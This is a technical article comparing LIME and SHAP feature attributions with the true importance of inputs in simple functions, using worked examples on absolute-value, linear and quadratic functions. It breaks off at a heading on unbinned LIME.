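# LIME and SHAP feature attributions compared with the true importance of inputs in simple functions

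## How LIME and SHAP score inputs, and what the scores can be checked against

LIME and SHAP explain single predictions of a machine-learning model. Each takes a model and one set of input values and returns a number for every input, called an attribution, which users read as a measure of how much that input mattered to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Its opening example is a model that predicts flu for a patient. The explanation lists sneezing and headache with weights in favour of the prediction, and the absence of fatigue with a weight against it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which is based on Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method in game theory for dividing a joint gain among the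 players who produced it.

Both methods are post hoc, meaning they run after training, and in their general form they need only the model's outputs on a list of inputs. The same code therefore works on a random forest, a neural network or a mathematical formula. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) names counterfactuals and exemplars (typical cases shown to the user) as other styles of explanation besides attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish attribution from interpretability, which belongs to a model whose structure a person can follow directly, and from the causal effect of changing an input in the world. Readers often confuse attribution with both. A high attribution for income in a credit model describes the model's output and does not show whether a pay rise would make the borrower more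 reliable.

Attributions are hard to check because people use these methods when they cannot work out for themselves how much each input matters. Comparing one method with another does not settle whether an attribution is correct. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues on six attribution methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Either at least some of the explanations ranked the inputs badly or the methods were measuring different things, and nobody can tell which when the model is opaque.

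Scores are easier to check when the function has a known formula. If the output is 3x₁ + x₂, anyone can see what each input does. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, a mathematical study of LIME's default software for tables of numbers, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) argue that if a method cannot explain how a linear model reached its value, there is little reason to trust it on a deep network. A method that passes this test may still fail on a more complicated function.

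Most of the worked examples use two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each uniformly distributed between −2 and 2, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.155. They explain the predictions at point A, where x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 1.9, and at point B, where x₁ = 1.9 and x₂ = 0.1. Both methods use enough samples to eliminate random noise, and the numbers are calculated from the published formulas. The rest of this section uses the function f(x₁, x₂) = |x₁|, the absolute value of x₁, which does not depend on x₂. Its average over the data is 1, and its output is 0.1 at A and 1.9 at B.

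### SHAP

A model cannot run with inputs missing, so SHAP uses a value function, v(S), to define the model's output when only the inputs in a set S are known. Usually, v(S) is computed using background data, a sample of ordinary inputs. The inputs in S keep their values from the point being explained, the others take their values from each background row in turn, and v(S) is the mean of the resulting outputs. When no inputs are known, v(∅) is therefore the average prediction over the background data, and when all are known, v(S) is the prediction being explained.

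For |x₁| at point A, the four values are 1 when neither input is known, 1 when only x₂ is known, 0.1 when only x₁ is known, and 0.1 when both are known.

Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) differently, as the expected output given the known values, but to compute it they substituted the average just described, which treats the inputs as independent. The first version is called conditional SHAP and the second marginal SHAP. They agree when the inputs are independent, as they are in the shared setup.

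The marginal contribution of an input i to a set S of known inputs that does not contain it is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in the output when i is added to S. In the example, x₁ contributes 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 whether or not x₂ is already known, and x₂ always contributes 0. In most functions, an input's contribution depends on which other inputs are already known.

Lundberg and Lee gave people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online piecework, a small case of this kind and asked how three men should split their earnings. The men answer questions, and the group earns $1 for each correct answer by its best member. They get 5, 4 and 0 right, so the group earns $5. The Shapley split pays each man the amount his arrival adds to the group's earnings, averaged over all six orders in which the men could arrive one at a time. The best man adds $5 in the three orders where he comes before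 the second-best and $1 in the other three, so he gets $3. The second-best adds $4 when he comes before the best and nothing when he comes after, so he gets $2. The third never adds anything, so he gets $0.

For d inputs the average over orderings has a compact form. Exactly |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! of the d! orderings place the members of S before i and everybody else after it, so the attribution of input i is

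φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out. This is the Shapley formula. (Readers who look it up in Lundberg and Lee should take the version in their discussion of Shapley regression values. The one in their Theorem 1 sums over sets that contain the input but keeps the weights for sets that do not.) With two inputs it shrinks to

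φ₁ = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1, 2}) − v({2}) ],

and the same for φ₂ with the indices exchanged.

For any single ordering, the contributions add up to v(all inputs) − v(∅), because every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. The same holds for the average over orderings, so the attributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also define missingness, which means that an input absent from the case gets an attribution of zero, and consistency, which means that an input's attribution cannot fall when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Their main theorem, which rests on older results in game theory, is that the Shapley formula is the only additive attribution method that satisfies all three properties. An additive attribution describes the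 output as a constant plus one term for each input.

The theorem fixes how to divide up the values v(S) once someone has chosen v. It doesn't determine which v to choose, which Sarpong and Commey consider often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. It also doesn't connect φᵢ to anything else a reader might want to know about the function, such as how fast the output changes with xᵢ. The theorem is often read as proof that SHAP values are the correct ones, but it doesn't establish that.

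The formula is expensive to apply, because d inputs have 2^d subsets. Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works for any model, turns the calculation into a regression. Write one row for each set S, with a 1 in the column of every known input, a 0 in the columns of the others, and v(S) as the target. Then fit a constant φ₀ plus one coefficient per input by least squares, giving each row the weight

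(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. For the empty and the full set the denominator is zero and the weight infinite, which in practice means that the fit must pass through those two values. Local accuracy enters the regression that way, as a constraint. In the case of the three men all six remaining sets happen to have weight 1/3, and ordinary least squares with the total held at 5 returns 3, 2 and 0 again. With four inputs the weights are 1/4 for sets of one or three and 1/8 for sets of two. Sets that are nearly empty or nearly full thus count for more, since they come closest to showing what one input does alone or what the prediction loses without it.

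When there are too many subsets to list, Kernel SHAP samples them. In the 2024 SHAP documentation, the default number of model evaluations per prediction is 2d + 2048, where d is the number of inputs. RAPIDS, a family of libraries for graphics processors, uses the same figure in its own Kernel SHAP. This is more than the number of subsets for up to eleven inputs. The examples with two inputs have only four subsets, so the regression can use all of them, and its scores have negligible random error when the background sample is large.

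### LIME for tables

LIME also fits a linear model to the outputs of the original one, but it is derived differently. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a simple model that imitates the original near the point being explained and need not match it elsewhere. LIME therefore chooses, from a set of simple models, the g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g reproduces the original function f on perturbed samples, π gives more weight to samples near the point, and Ω penalises complexity in g. The chosen g is called the surrogate, and its coefficients are the attributions.

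How LIME perturbs an input depends on the type of data. For text, it deletes words from the document, and for images it greys out patches. There is no obvious way to remove a value from a column of numbers, so the software groups the values into bins. The following description of the default settings is based on Garreau and von Luxburg's account, with the shared setup filled in.

LIME first cuts the range of each input into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. In the shared setup the cuts fall at −1, 0 and 1, and the bin centres are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Point A has x₁ in the bin from 0 to 1 and x₂ in the bin from 1 to 2.

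LIME then draws perturbed samples. For each input, it picks one of the four bins with equal probability and draws a value from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges, using the mean and spread of the training data in that bin. Because it samples each input separately, any correlation between the inputs is lost. LIME runs the original model on each sample to get its output. It also converts each sample into zeros and ones, setting zⱼ to 1 if input j is in the same bin as it is at the point being explained, and to 0 otherwise. At A, the sample (0.8, −1.3) becomes (1, 0).

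A sample that misses m of A's bins gets the weight exp(−m / 2ν²), where the bandwidth ν sets how quickly weight falls as misses increase. This weight has little to do with ordinary distance. The sample (0.95, 1.05) keeps full weight because it shares both bins with A, even though it lies 1.2 units away. The sample (−0.05, 1.9) is only 0.15 units from A but loses weight because it is on the other side of a bin edge.

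Sources disagree on the default bandwidth. Garreau and von Luxburg write it as √(0.75d). LIME's documentation gives it as "sqrt (number of columns) * 0.75", which is 0.75√d, and the source code shown in Snyk's *How to use lime* confirms that reading. For two inputs, the library's bandwidth is therefore 1.06 rather than 1.22. This lowers the weight of a sample that misses one bin from 0.72 to 0.64, and the weight of one that misses two from 0.51 to 0.41. The calculations use the library's value. The original paper's weighting formula also differs from the library's, because it lacks the 2 in front of ν² that the library introduces by taking a square root.

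Neither default is very local. A random sample misses the point's bin in about three inputs out of four. Under the library's bandwidth, a sample that misses in exactly three quarters of the inputs still has a weight of 0.51, about half that of a perfect match, regardless of the number of inputs. LIME's neighbourhood is in effect the whole data range, with some extra emphasis on the point's own bins.

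In the last step, LIME regresses the outputs on the zeros and ones, using these weights. By default it uses 5,000 samples and ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls coefficients slightly towards zero. Garreau and von Luxburg found that with this many samples, the pull makes almost no difference at ordinary bandwidths. If there are more inputs than the user wants to see (ten by default), the software may also discard some before the final fit. This cannot happen with only two inputs.

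The coefficient of zⱼ is the change in the surrogate's output when input j moves from another bin into the bin of the point being explained. For a function of one input, it equals the function's average over that bin minus its average over the other bins, and it does not depend on the bandwidth. At A, |x₁| averages 0.5 over the bin from 0 to 1 and (1.5 + 0.5 + 1.5) / 3 = 1.17 over the other three, so the coefficient is −0.67. At B, the averages are 1.5 and 0.83, so the coefficient is +0.67.

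LIME has no counterpart to local accuracy, so its coefficients need not sum to the prediction minus the average. At A they do not sum to that difference, which is −0.9. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights are chosen by rule of thumb and do not recover the Shapley values. In their experiments on two decision trees, LIME's scores could differ significantly from SHAP values. They regard this as a defect, which it is if the aim is to divide the prediction among the inputs, but LIME was designed to match the model's behaviour near the point. Its default form for tables serves that aim poorly too, because the coefficients depend only on which bins the point falls into, as Garreau and von Luxburg stress. Every point between 0 and 1 in x₁ and between 1 and 2 in x₂ therefore receives the same explanation as A.

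Users can switch the binning off. Below, "binned LIME" means the default and "unbinned LIME" means the version without bins. In unbinned LIME, according to LIME's documentation, the software draws each input from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the training data. Distance is ordinary Euclidean distance, and the surrogate is fitted to the values themselves instead of zeros and ones. Each coefficient is then a slope, the change in the surrogate's output for a given change in the input. If the software rescales the inputs to units of standard deviation before the fit, dividing the coefficient by the standard deviation (1.155 in the shared setup) gives the change per unit. The worked examples use the slope per unit.

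Unless the user sets `sample_around_instance`, LIME draws its samples from a normal distribution centered on the mean of the data, which may be far from the point being explained. At A, x₂ = 1.9 is 1.65 standard deviations above the mean, so only about one sample in twenty has a larger x₂. The surrogate is therefore fitted around 1.9 almost entirely to samples with smaller x₂. How much the weights correct for this depends on the bandwidth.

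Unbinned LIME is closer to what most people understand by "local linear approximation", the phrase in the README of LIME's code repository. Garreau and von Luxburg cite a result by Agarwal and colleagues that unbinned LIME is close to methods based on the gradient, the list of the function's partial derivatives. The repository's list of future work includes finding something better than binning, with the remark that binning is easier to interpret. A user who reads "x₁ between 0 and 1" next to a bar knows which range of values the bar refers to.

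### Candidates for the true importance

The founding papers for LIME and SHAP both report tests against known answers, but they define the correct answer differently. To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, limiting each model to at most ten words for any one review, so that the words it used were known. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of these words for both kinds of model on both datasets. A greedy method that removes one word after another did much worse on the trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

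The result counts in LIME's favour, but it covers little of what people use the scores for. Recall is the share of the words the model used that appear in the explanation. It doesn't penalise an explanation for also listing unused words, and the explanations had room for ten words even when the model had used three. It also doesn't test whether the scores had the right size or sign. The inputs were words, present or absent, so the result doesn't test the quartile bins that LIME uses for tabular data.

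Lundberg and Lee compared the scores with people's judgments. Participants assigned credit in two stories, one about three men sharing $5 and the other about a sickness score. The sickness score is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. Participants divided the score of a patient with both symptoms, and their answers in the two stories agreed much better with SHAP than with the competing methods. If absence means not having the symptom, the Shapley formula gives each symptom 1, the average of the 5 it adds when it comes first and the 3 it takes away when it comes second. Yet curing only the cough would raise this patient's score from 2 to 5, so a doctor would be wrong to read "+1 for cough" as "without the cough the score would be lower". The participants' agreement with SHAP is good evidence that it matches a common sense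 of fair division, but it is no evidence about what happens when an input changes.

At least five quantities have a claim to the name of true importance, and a known formula makes each of them computable.

The least demanding check is whether the function uses the input at all, meaning that changing that input alone changes the output at some point. Ribeiro and colleagues tested something close to this. The answer is either yes or no, and a large score for an unused input needs an explanation.

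The slope is the partial derivative of the function with respect to one input at the point explained. It measures how the output responds to a small change in that input, and it is the natural standard for checking unbinned LIME scores.

If the function is a sum of terms with one input each, every input also has a centred contribution, which is the value of its term at the point minus the average of that term over the data. This measures how far the input moves the output from its average, so it is the obvious standard for checking SHAP. A function whose inputs interact, such as a product, can't be split into such terms, so its inputs have no centred contributions.

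Some sets of input values guarantee a prediction whatever the other inputs are. An input is logically relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one such set from which no value can be dropped without losing the guarantee. A model can use an input that is irrelevant to a particular prediction. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a high income or a guarantor. If an applicant has a high income and no guarantor, the income alone guarantees approval, so the guarantor field is irrelevant to that decision, even though the rule uses it for other applicants.

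The last candidate is an input's association with the outcome in the data, measured for instance by a correlation. This describes the data more than the function. Postcode may be correlated with loan defaults in a bank's records even if the bank's model does not use it.

Set against |x₁|, the simplest function that will do, they come apart at once. The last two rows add the scores worked out above.

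| | x₁ at A | x₁ at B | x₂ at A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function uses the input | yes | yes | no |
| Slope | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Centred contribution | −0.9 | +0.9 | 0 |
| Relevant | yes | yes | no |
| Correlation with the output | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal SHAP | −0.9 | +0.9 | 0 |
| Binned LIME | −0.67 | +0.67 | 0 |

The slope of x₁ is the same at both points, because a slight increase in x₁ raises the output equally at each. The centred contribution changes sign, because 0.1 is an unusually small output and 1.9 an unusually large one. The correlation is zero, even though x₁ determines the output completely, because the rise to the right of zero cancels the fall to the left. A measure that also picks up curved relationships, such as the share of the output's variance that x₁ accounts for, would give 100 per cent. All of these numbers are correct. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of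 two attribution methods is correct is usually an ill-posed question, and in a case like this one they are right until someone says what the score is for, after which the question has an answer. For example, a user who takes the SHAP value of −0.9 at A to mean that raising x₁ would lower the output is mistaken, because the formula shows that raising x₁ there raises the output.

SHAP matches the centred contribution exactly here. Binned LIME's score has the same sign as the centred contribution, but its size matches none of the candidates. As x₁ increases from 0.99 to 1.01, the SHAP value rises from −0.01 to +0.01, so the only input the function uses gets almost no credit near x₁ = 1. Over the same step, LIME's coefficient jumps from −0.67 to +0.67 as the point crosses into the next bin.

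## A linear function

Unlike |x₁|, the function f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂ uses both inputs and has the same slopes everywhere. Raising x₁ by 0.1 always adds 0.3 to the output, and raising x₂ by 0.1 always adds 0.1. Both inputs average zero over the data, so the output does too. The output is 2.2 at A, where x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 1.9, and 5.8 at B, where x₁ = 1.9 and x₂ = 0.1.

SHAP needs four values at A. The value function gives 0 when neither input is known, 0.3 when only x₁ is known, 1.9 when only x₂ is known and 2.2 when both are. Learning x₁ adds 0.3 whether it comes first or second, so averaging over the two orders changes nothing, and the same goes for the 1.9 that x₂ adds. For any linear function, marginal SHAP works out as

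φᵢ = wᵢ · (xᵢ − mean of xᵢ),

where wᵢ is the coefficient of input i. Lundberg and Lee state this as a corollary and credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with noticing it earlier. It is exactly the centred contribution.

The corollary wrongly gives the base value, from which the attributions start, as the constant term of the function. The base value is the average prediction, which equals the constant term only if the coefficients times the input means add up to zero, as they do here. Suppose the background data held only rows with x₂ above 1, so that x₂ averaged 1.5. The average prediction would then be 1.5. The SHAP value of x₁ at A would stay at 0.3, but that of x₂ would drop from 1.9 to 0.4, although neither the function nor the point had changed. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) starts from the output with no inputs known, which gives 1.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 2.2,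 the function's output at A. Starting from the constant term, which is zero, would give only 0.7.

Binned LIME multiplies each coefficient by the gap between the centre of the point's bin and the average centre of the other three bins. At A, x₁ lies in the bin centred on 0.5, and the other centres average −0.17. The gap is 0.67, and multiplying it by the coefficient of 3 gives a score of 2. For x₂, the bin centre is 1.5 and the others average −0.5, so the gap is 2. Its coefficient is 1, so the score is also 2.

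Unbinned LIME returns the slopes of f. Its surrogate is a linear function of the input values, so it can match f exactly, wherever the samples lie and whatever the bandwidth.

| | x₁ at A | x₂ at A | x₁ at B | x₂ at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Centred contribution | 0.3 | 1.9 | 5.7 | 0.1 |
| Marginal SHAP | 0.3 | 1.9 | 5.7 | 0.1 |
| Binned LIME | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Unbinned LIME | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

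At A, x₁ ranks first by slope, x₂ ranks first by SHAP by a factor of six, and the two tie under binned LIME. In practice nobody would see the tie, because with LIME's default of 5,000 samples each score has a random error of about 0.1, and either input could rank first in a given run. At B, x₁ ranks first by every measure, but the ratio between the two scores is 3 for the slopes, 57 for SHAP and 9 for binned LIME.

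The SHAP ranking at A explains well why the output is 2.2 when the average is 0. Most of the difference comes from x₂, which is near the top of its range, while x₁ is close to its mean. The ranking is a bad guide to which input to change to raise the output further. Although x₂ has the higher SHAP value, it can rise by only 0.1 before reaching the edge of the data, which would add 0.1 to the output. Raising x₁ to the edge would add 5.7.

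One weakness of slopes is that they depend on the inputs' units. If x₁ were recorded in units a tenth of the size, its values would be ten times larger and its coefficient would fall from 3 to 0.3. x₂ would then have the steeper slope, even though the function's outputs would be the same. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) lists immunity to such changes among the properties one may want in an attribution method, and gives the example of a model that takes temperature as an input. SHAP values and binned LIME scores have this property on a linear function, but slopes don't unless the user first converts every input to a common scale, such as standard deviations.

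### The closed form for binned LIME

The LIME scores in the table follow from a theorem by Garreau and von Luxburg. They showed that for any bounded function, and without the ridge penalty, LIME's coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of samples grows. With p bins per input, d inputs and bandwidth ν, the value for input j is

βⱼ = [ p²c² · E(π zⱼ f) − pc · E(π f) ] / [ c^d · (pc − 1) ], where c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p) · exp(−1 / 2ν²).

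Here π is a sample's weight, zⱼ is 1 if the sample shares the explained point's bin for input j and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over perturbed samples. The first average includes only samples in that bin and the second includes all of them, so the coefficient compares the function's output inside the bin with its output overall.

For a sum of one-input terms, the score of each input depends on its own term and on nothing else in the function. If that term is linear, with coefficient λⱼ, the formula collapses to

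βⱼ = λⱼ · (1 / (p − 1)) · Σ (m* − m_b),

where m_b is the average value of input j among the samples in bin b, m* is the same average for the point's own bin, and the sum runs over all p bins. In the shared setup these averages are the bin centres. The bandwidth has disappeared. LIME multiplies the weight of a sample by the same factor whichever wrong bin it falls into, so changing the factor leaves the average over the wrong bins where it was.

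The sum can be rearranged into p / (p − 1) times the difference between m* and the average of all the bins, which here is the mean of the data. Although LIME is designed to be local, on a linear function binned LIME with four bins therefore gives the SHAP values for the input moved to the centre of its bin, enlarged by a third. At A, it moves x₁ from 0.1 up to 0.5 and x₂ from 1.9 down to 1.5. The centred contributions of the moved point are 1.5 and 1.5, and enlarging them by a third gives 2 and 2.

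Garreau and von Luxburg count it as a strength of LIME that an input's score is proportional to its coefficient. Doubling the coefficient of x₁ does double its score. But the constant of proportionality differs between inputs because it depends on the bin each input is in, so a user can't rank the coefficients by their scores. At A, the constant is 0.67 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, so coefficients of 3 and 1 get equal scores.

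They also identify this property with the proportionality axiom in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, but that axiom is different. It applies to functions that depend only on the sum of the inputs, measured from a baseline of zero, and requires attributions proportional to the input values. For x₁ + x₂ at A, the attributions should therefore have a ratio of 1 to 19. SHAP gives 0.1 and 1.9, which satisfies the axiom, while binned LIME gives 0.67 and 2, a ratio of 1 to 3.

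Binned LIME gives a score of zero to any input that the function does not use, which is a minimal requirement for an attribution method. Garreau and von Luxburg proved this for every bounded function, linear or not. They also checked it on a wine-quality dataset with a kernel regression that left out the last six inputs, and LIME's coefficients for those six were zero apart from sampling noise.

A corollary of the theorem also limits how much small errors in the function can change the coefficients. With two inputs, four bins and the library's bandwidth, changing the output by at most 0.01 at every point shifts the scores by less than 0.07. There is no such limit for small changes in the point being explained.

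### Bin edges and the number of bins

Moving x₁ from 0.1 to −0.1 puts the point in a different cell, or combination of bins. The output falls by 0.6, the SHAP value of x₁ goes from 0.3 to −0.3, and the slope stays at 3. The LIME score goes from 2 to −2. A reader comparing the two LIME scores would conclude that x₁ had changed from a reason for a high output to an equally strong reason for a low one. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that jumps like this could explain the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola observed in LIME's explanations.

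The next table covers the range of x₁. The last column shows the scores with five equally filled bins, whose edges are at −1.2, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.2.

| x₁ | Slope | Marginal SHAP | LIME, four bins | LIME, five bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 3 | −0.3 | −2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 3 | 3.3 | 6 | 3 |
| 1.9 | 3 | 5.7 | 6 | 6 |

With five bins, x₁ = 0.1 falls in the middle one. That bin's centre is 0 and the other four centres average 0, so the score is 0, and it would be 0 even if the function's coefficient were 3,000. Garreau and von Luxburg call this cancellation and demonstrated it with a linear function of ten inputs, each with training data spread evenly between −10 and 10. They explained the same point with four bins and then with five, using 100 runs of 5,000 samples each time. LIME's coefficients were clearly different from zero with four bins,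 but all ten were close to zero with five, as the formula predicts for a point near the middle of every range.

They regard this as a bad property because a change in the number of bins can make an important input drop out of an explanation. They are right if the score is supposed to show how strongly the function depends on the input. It also matters in practice, because the software lists only ten inputs by default and might leave out the one with the largest coefficient. But SHAP also gives x₁ a very small attribution at A, because an input at its mean does not move the output away from the average. The five-bin score of 0 is a much better estimate of the centred contribution, which is 0.3, than the four-bin score of 2. The four-bin score is the odd one, because its absolute value is never below 2, even when x₁ is almost exactly average.

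On linear functions, a change of sign at a bin edge does not make LIME violate demand monotonicity, although Garreau and von Luxburg say it does. This rule, from the same list of axioms, applies to functions that never fall as an input rises, and requires the input's attribution to move only upwards when its value goes up. From the lowest bin to the highest, LIME's scores for x₁ are −6, −2, 2 and 6. The size of the steps at the edges is a problem, but every step is upwards, so the scores follow the rule except where they are flat within each bin.

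More bins make the steps smaller. With p bins, the score of x₁ jumps by 12 / (p − 1) at each edge, which is 4 with four bins, 3 with five and 1.33 with ten. Ten bins would give scores of 0.67 and 2 at A, and a hundred would give 0.30 and 1.92, close to the SHAP values. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend more bins to users who care about the exact value of an input. As the number of bins grows, the scores for a linear function approach the centred contributions, 0.3 and 1.9. Switching binning off gives a different quantity, the slopes 3 and 1, although Garreau and von Luxburg describe it as the limit of adding more bins.

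Fine bins also make the scores less precise. With a hundred bins, only about 50 of the 5,000 samples share the point's bin for any one input, and the random error in the score of x₂ grows to about 0.5. Coarse bins cause a different problem for functions with thresholds, because a bin can straddle a threshold, but a linear function has no thresholds.

### What the surrogate predicts

LIME's surrogate can also be checked by comparing its prediction at A with f. Its intercept is −1, the average output of samples that miss both of A's bins. Adding 2 for each matching bin gives a prediction of 3.0, while f is 2.2 at A. The surrogate predicts 3.0 for every point in A's cell. This is the average of f over the cell, where f ranges from 1 at one corner to 5 at the opposite one.

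Garreau and von Luxburg show that LIME lacks local accuracy because the surrogate is the same throughout a cell and so cannot match a function that varies inside it. The attributions are further off than the surrogate's prediction. They add up to 4 at A, where the prediction exceeds the average by 2.2, and to 6.67 at B, where it exceeds the average by 5.8. Even at the centre of A's cell, where the surrogate's prediction of 3.0 is right, they add up to 4. This is because LIME measures from the samples that miss every bin, whose average is −1, while SHAP measures from the average prediction, which is 0. People often draw SHAP values as bars that build up from the average to the prediction, but LIME scores drawn this way will not end at the prediction.

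### Simulations with more inputs

These results assume that LIME draws enough samples to reach its limiting values, but the theorem gives little guidance on how many it needs. Its required sample size grows with the seventh power of the number of inputs and the eighth power of the number of bins. For the two-input function here, the bound calls for more than 10¹⁵ samples to give a 95 per cent chance of coming within 1 of the limiting coefficients. The bound is evidently very loose, so evidence that LIME's default of 5,000 samples is enough has to come from experiments.

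Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME on linear functions with arbitrary coefficients, once with 10 inputs and once with 20. They used 5,000 samples, repeated each explanation 100 times, and turned off the step that discards inputs. The average scores matched the closed-form formula in both cases. These results are good evidence that the formula describes the actual software, but they don't test whether the scores are useful, because the formula includes all the effects of the bins.

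The same two researchers had earlier studied a modified version of LIME in *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020). That version weights each sample by its ordinary distance from the point rather than by the number of bins it misses. They applied it to 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further inputs that the function ignores, using 10,000 samples and 20 repetitions. The ignored inputs correctly scored zero. The other two scored about 11.4 and −4.1, although their coefficients are equal in size. When the researchers lowered the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53, the score of x₂ became zero, but that of x₁ did not. They concluded that users should not give too much importance to the size of LIME's coefficients.

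The default software does not have this fault, because the bandwidth does not affect its scores for linear functions. The warning about the size of scores still applies, because inputs with equal coefficients get different scores when they fall in different bins, and the number of bins can reduce an input's score to zero.

### A test against the coefficients

A linear function seems ideal for testing attribution methods. *Learning outside the Black-Box* (Crabbe, Zame and colleagues, 2020) used linear functions to compare LIME and SHAP with Symbolic Pursuit, a new method that approximates a model with a short formula meant to hold over the whole range of inputs. The comparison needed a function whose feature importance was "known unambiguously". Each function had three inputs between 0 and 1 and coefficients drawn at random between 1 and 10, and the paper treated the coefficients as the true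 importances. Each run scored the three methods on 30 test points, after scaling the true and estimated importances to length 1. Over 100 runs, the mean squared error was 0.66 ± 0.07 for LIME, 0.66 ± 0.07 for SHAP and 0.02 ± 0.05 for Symbolic Pursuit.

LIME and SHAP scored badly here, but a flawless set of centred contributions would have scored almost the same. The coefficients are always positive, while the inputs average 0.5, so a centred contribution is negative whenever its input is below 0.5, which happens half the time. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their dot product, and the dot product here averages zero because each contribution is equally likely to be positive or negative. The expected squared distance is therefore 2, or 0.67 for each of the three coefficients. The expected spread between runs of 30 points is between 0.07 and 0.08. Both figures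 are almost exactly what Crabbe and colleagues found.

The same reasoning applies to binned LIME, whose attributions are also negative for inputs in the lower two bins. Unbinned LIME would have returned the coefficients and scored close to zero, so Crabbe and colleagues very probably ran LIME with its default settings. A method that returned three random numbers, as often negative as positive, would also have scored 0.67, so the test could not distinguish perfect centred contributions from noise.

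The 0.66 reflects a choice about what counts as true importance, not a calculation error by either method. Benchmarks built from other additive functions have to make the same choice. The result still matters to anyone who wants coefficients, because a SHAP value read as a coefficient will be badly wrong and will often have the wrong sign. On this function, dividing each SHAP attribution by the difference between the input and its mean recovers the coefficients. At A, this gives 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 and 1.9 / 1.9 = 1, and the same division would have reduced SHAP's error in the test to almost zero. It works because a linear function has only one slope per input.

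## A function with a curved response to one input

When the response to an input is curved, dividing the input's SHAP value by its distance from its mean no longer gives the slope. An example is the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂. Its average over the data is 1.33, because x₁² averages 4/3 between −2 and 2. Its output is 1.91 at A and 3.71 at B. The slope for x₂ is 1 everywhere, while the slope for x₁ is 2x₁, which is 0.2 at A, 3.8 at B and negative when x₁ is below zero.

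Learning that x₁ = 0.1 replaces the average of x₁², which is 4/3, with 0.01, whether or not x₂ is already known. The SHAP value of x₁ is therefore x₁² − 4/3, or −1.32 at A. The SHAP value of x₂ is x₂ itself, as it was for the linear function. Dividing the SHAP value of x₁ by its distance from the mean now gives −13.2 at A and 1.2 at B, and neither is close to the slope.

The SHAP value of x₁ is lowest at x₁ = 0, where it is −1.33. The curve is flat there, so a small change in x₁ barely changes the output. At x₁ = 1.155, one standard deviation from the mean, the SHAP value is 0 even though the slope is 2.31, more than twice the slope for x₂.

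Binned LIME gives x₁ one of only two scores. x₁² averages about 0.33 in the two inner bins and about 2.33 in the two outer ones, so the score is −1.33 when x₁ is between −1 and 1 and +1.33 when it is outside that range. As with the linear function, each score is the SHAP value averaged over the bin and multiplied by 4/3. When x₁ is between 1 and 1.155, the LIME score is +1.33 but the SHAP value is slightly negative, because x₁² is still below its overall average.

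### SHAP values as a curve

SHAP values from many points show that the response bends, which a single value of −1.32 cannot show. Plotted against x₁, they form the parabola x₁², lowered by 4/3. Between x₁ = 0.1 and x₁ = 1.9, the SHAP value rises from −1.32 to 2.28. This rise of 3.6 is exactly how much the output increases when only x₁ changes. Neighbouring points also give the slope. At 1.8 and 1.9 the SHAP values are 1.91 and 2.28, so the function rises by 0.37 over a step of 0.1, a slope of about 3.7. Different background data would raise or lower the whole curve without changing its shape.

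The change in x₁'s score from −1.32 in one case to +2.28 in another correctly reflects the bend in the function, though it might look like a sign of an unstable method. A method that gave x₁ the same score in both cases would not show the bend.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved that this also holds for generalized additive models (GAMs), which are sums of terms that each depend on one input and can have any shape. Marginal SHAP recovers each term up to a constant even if the inputs are strongly correlated, while conditional SHAP does so only if they are independent.

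They also checked whether the result holds despite the approximations in the software. They trained a GAM on commuting data from US census surveys and ran Kernel SHAP with its default settings. For the input they plotted, a code for the area where a person works, the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's own stepped curve. This is one simple example, but it is a harder test than a parabola because a smooth approximation can't match a step.

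Bordt and von Luxburg conclude that SHAP values do not depend on how the function behaves near the point and are unrelated to the gradient. At x₁ = 1.9, the SHAP value depends on how 1.9² compares with the average of x₁² over the whole range. Adding a sharp wiggle to the curve just beside 1.9 would not change the SHAP value at 1.9 as long as the average stayed the same. The plotted curve would show the wiggle only if some of the explained points fell on it.

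### The slope from unbinned LIME

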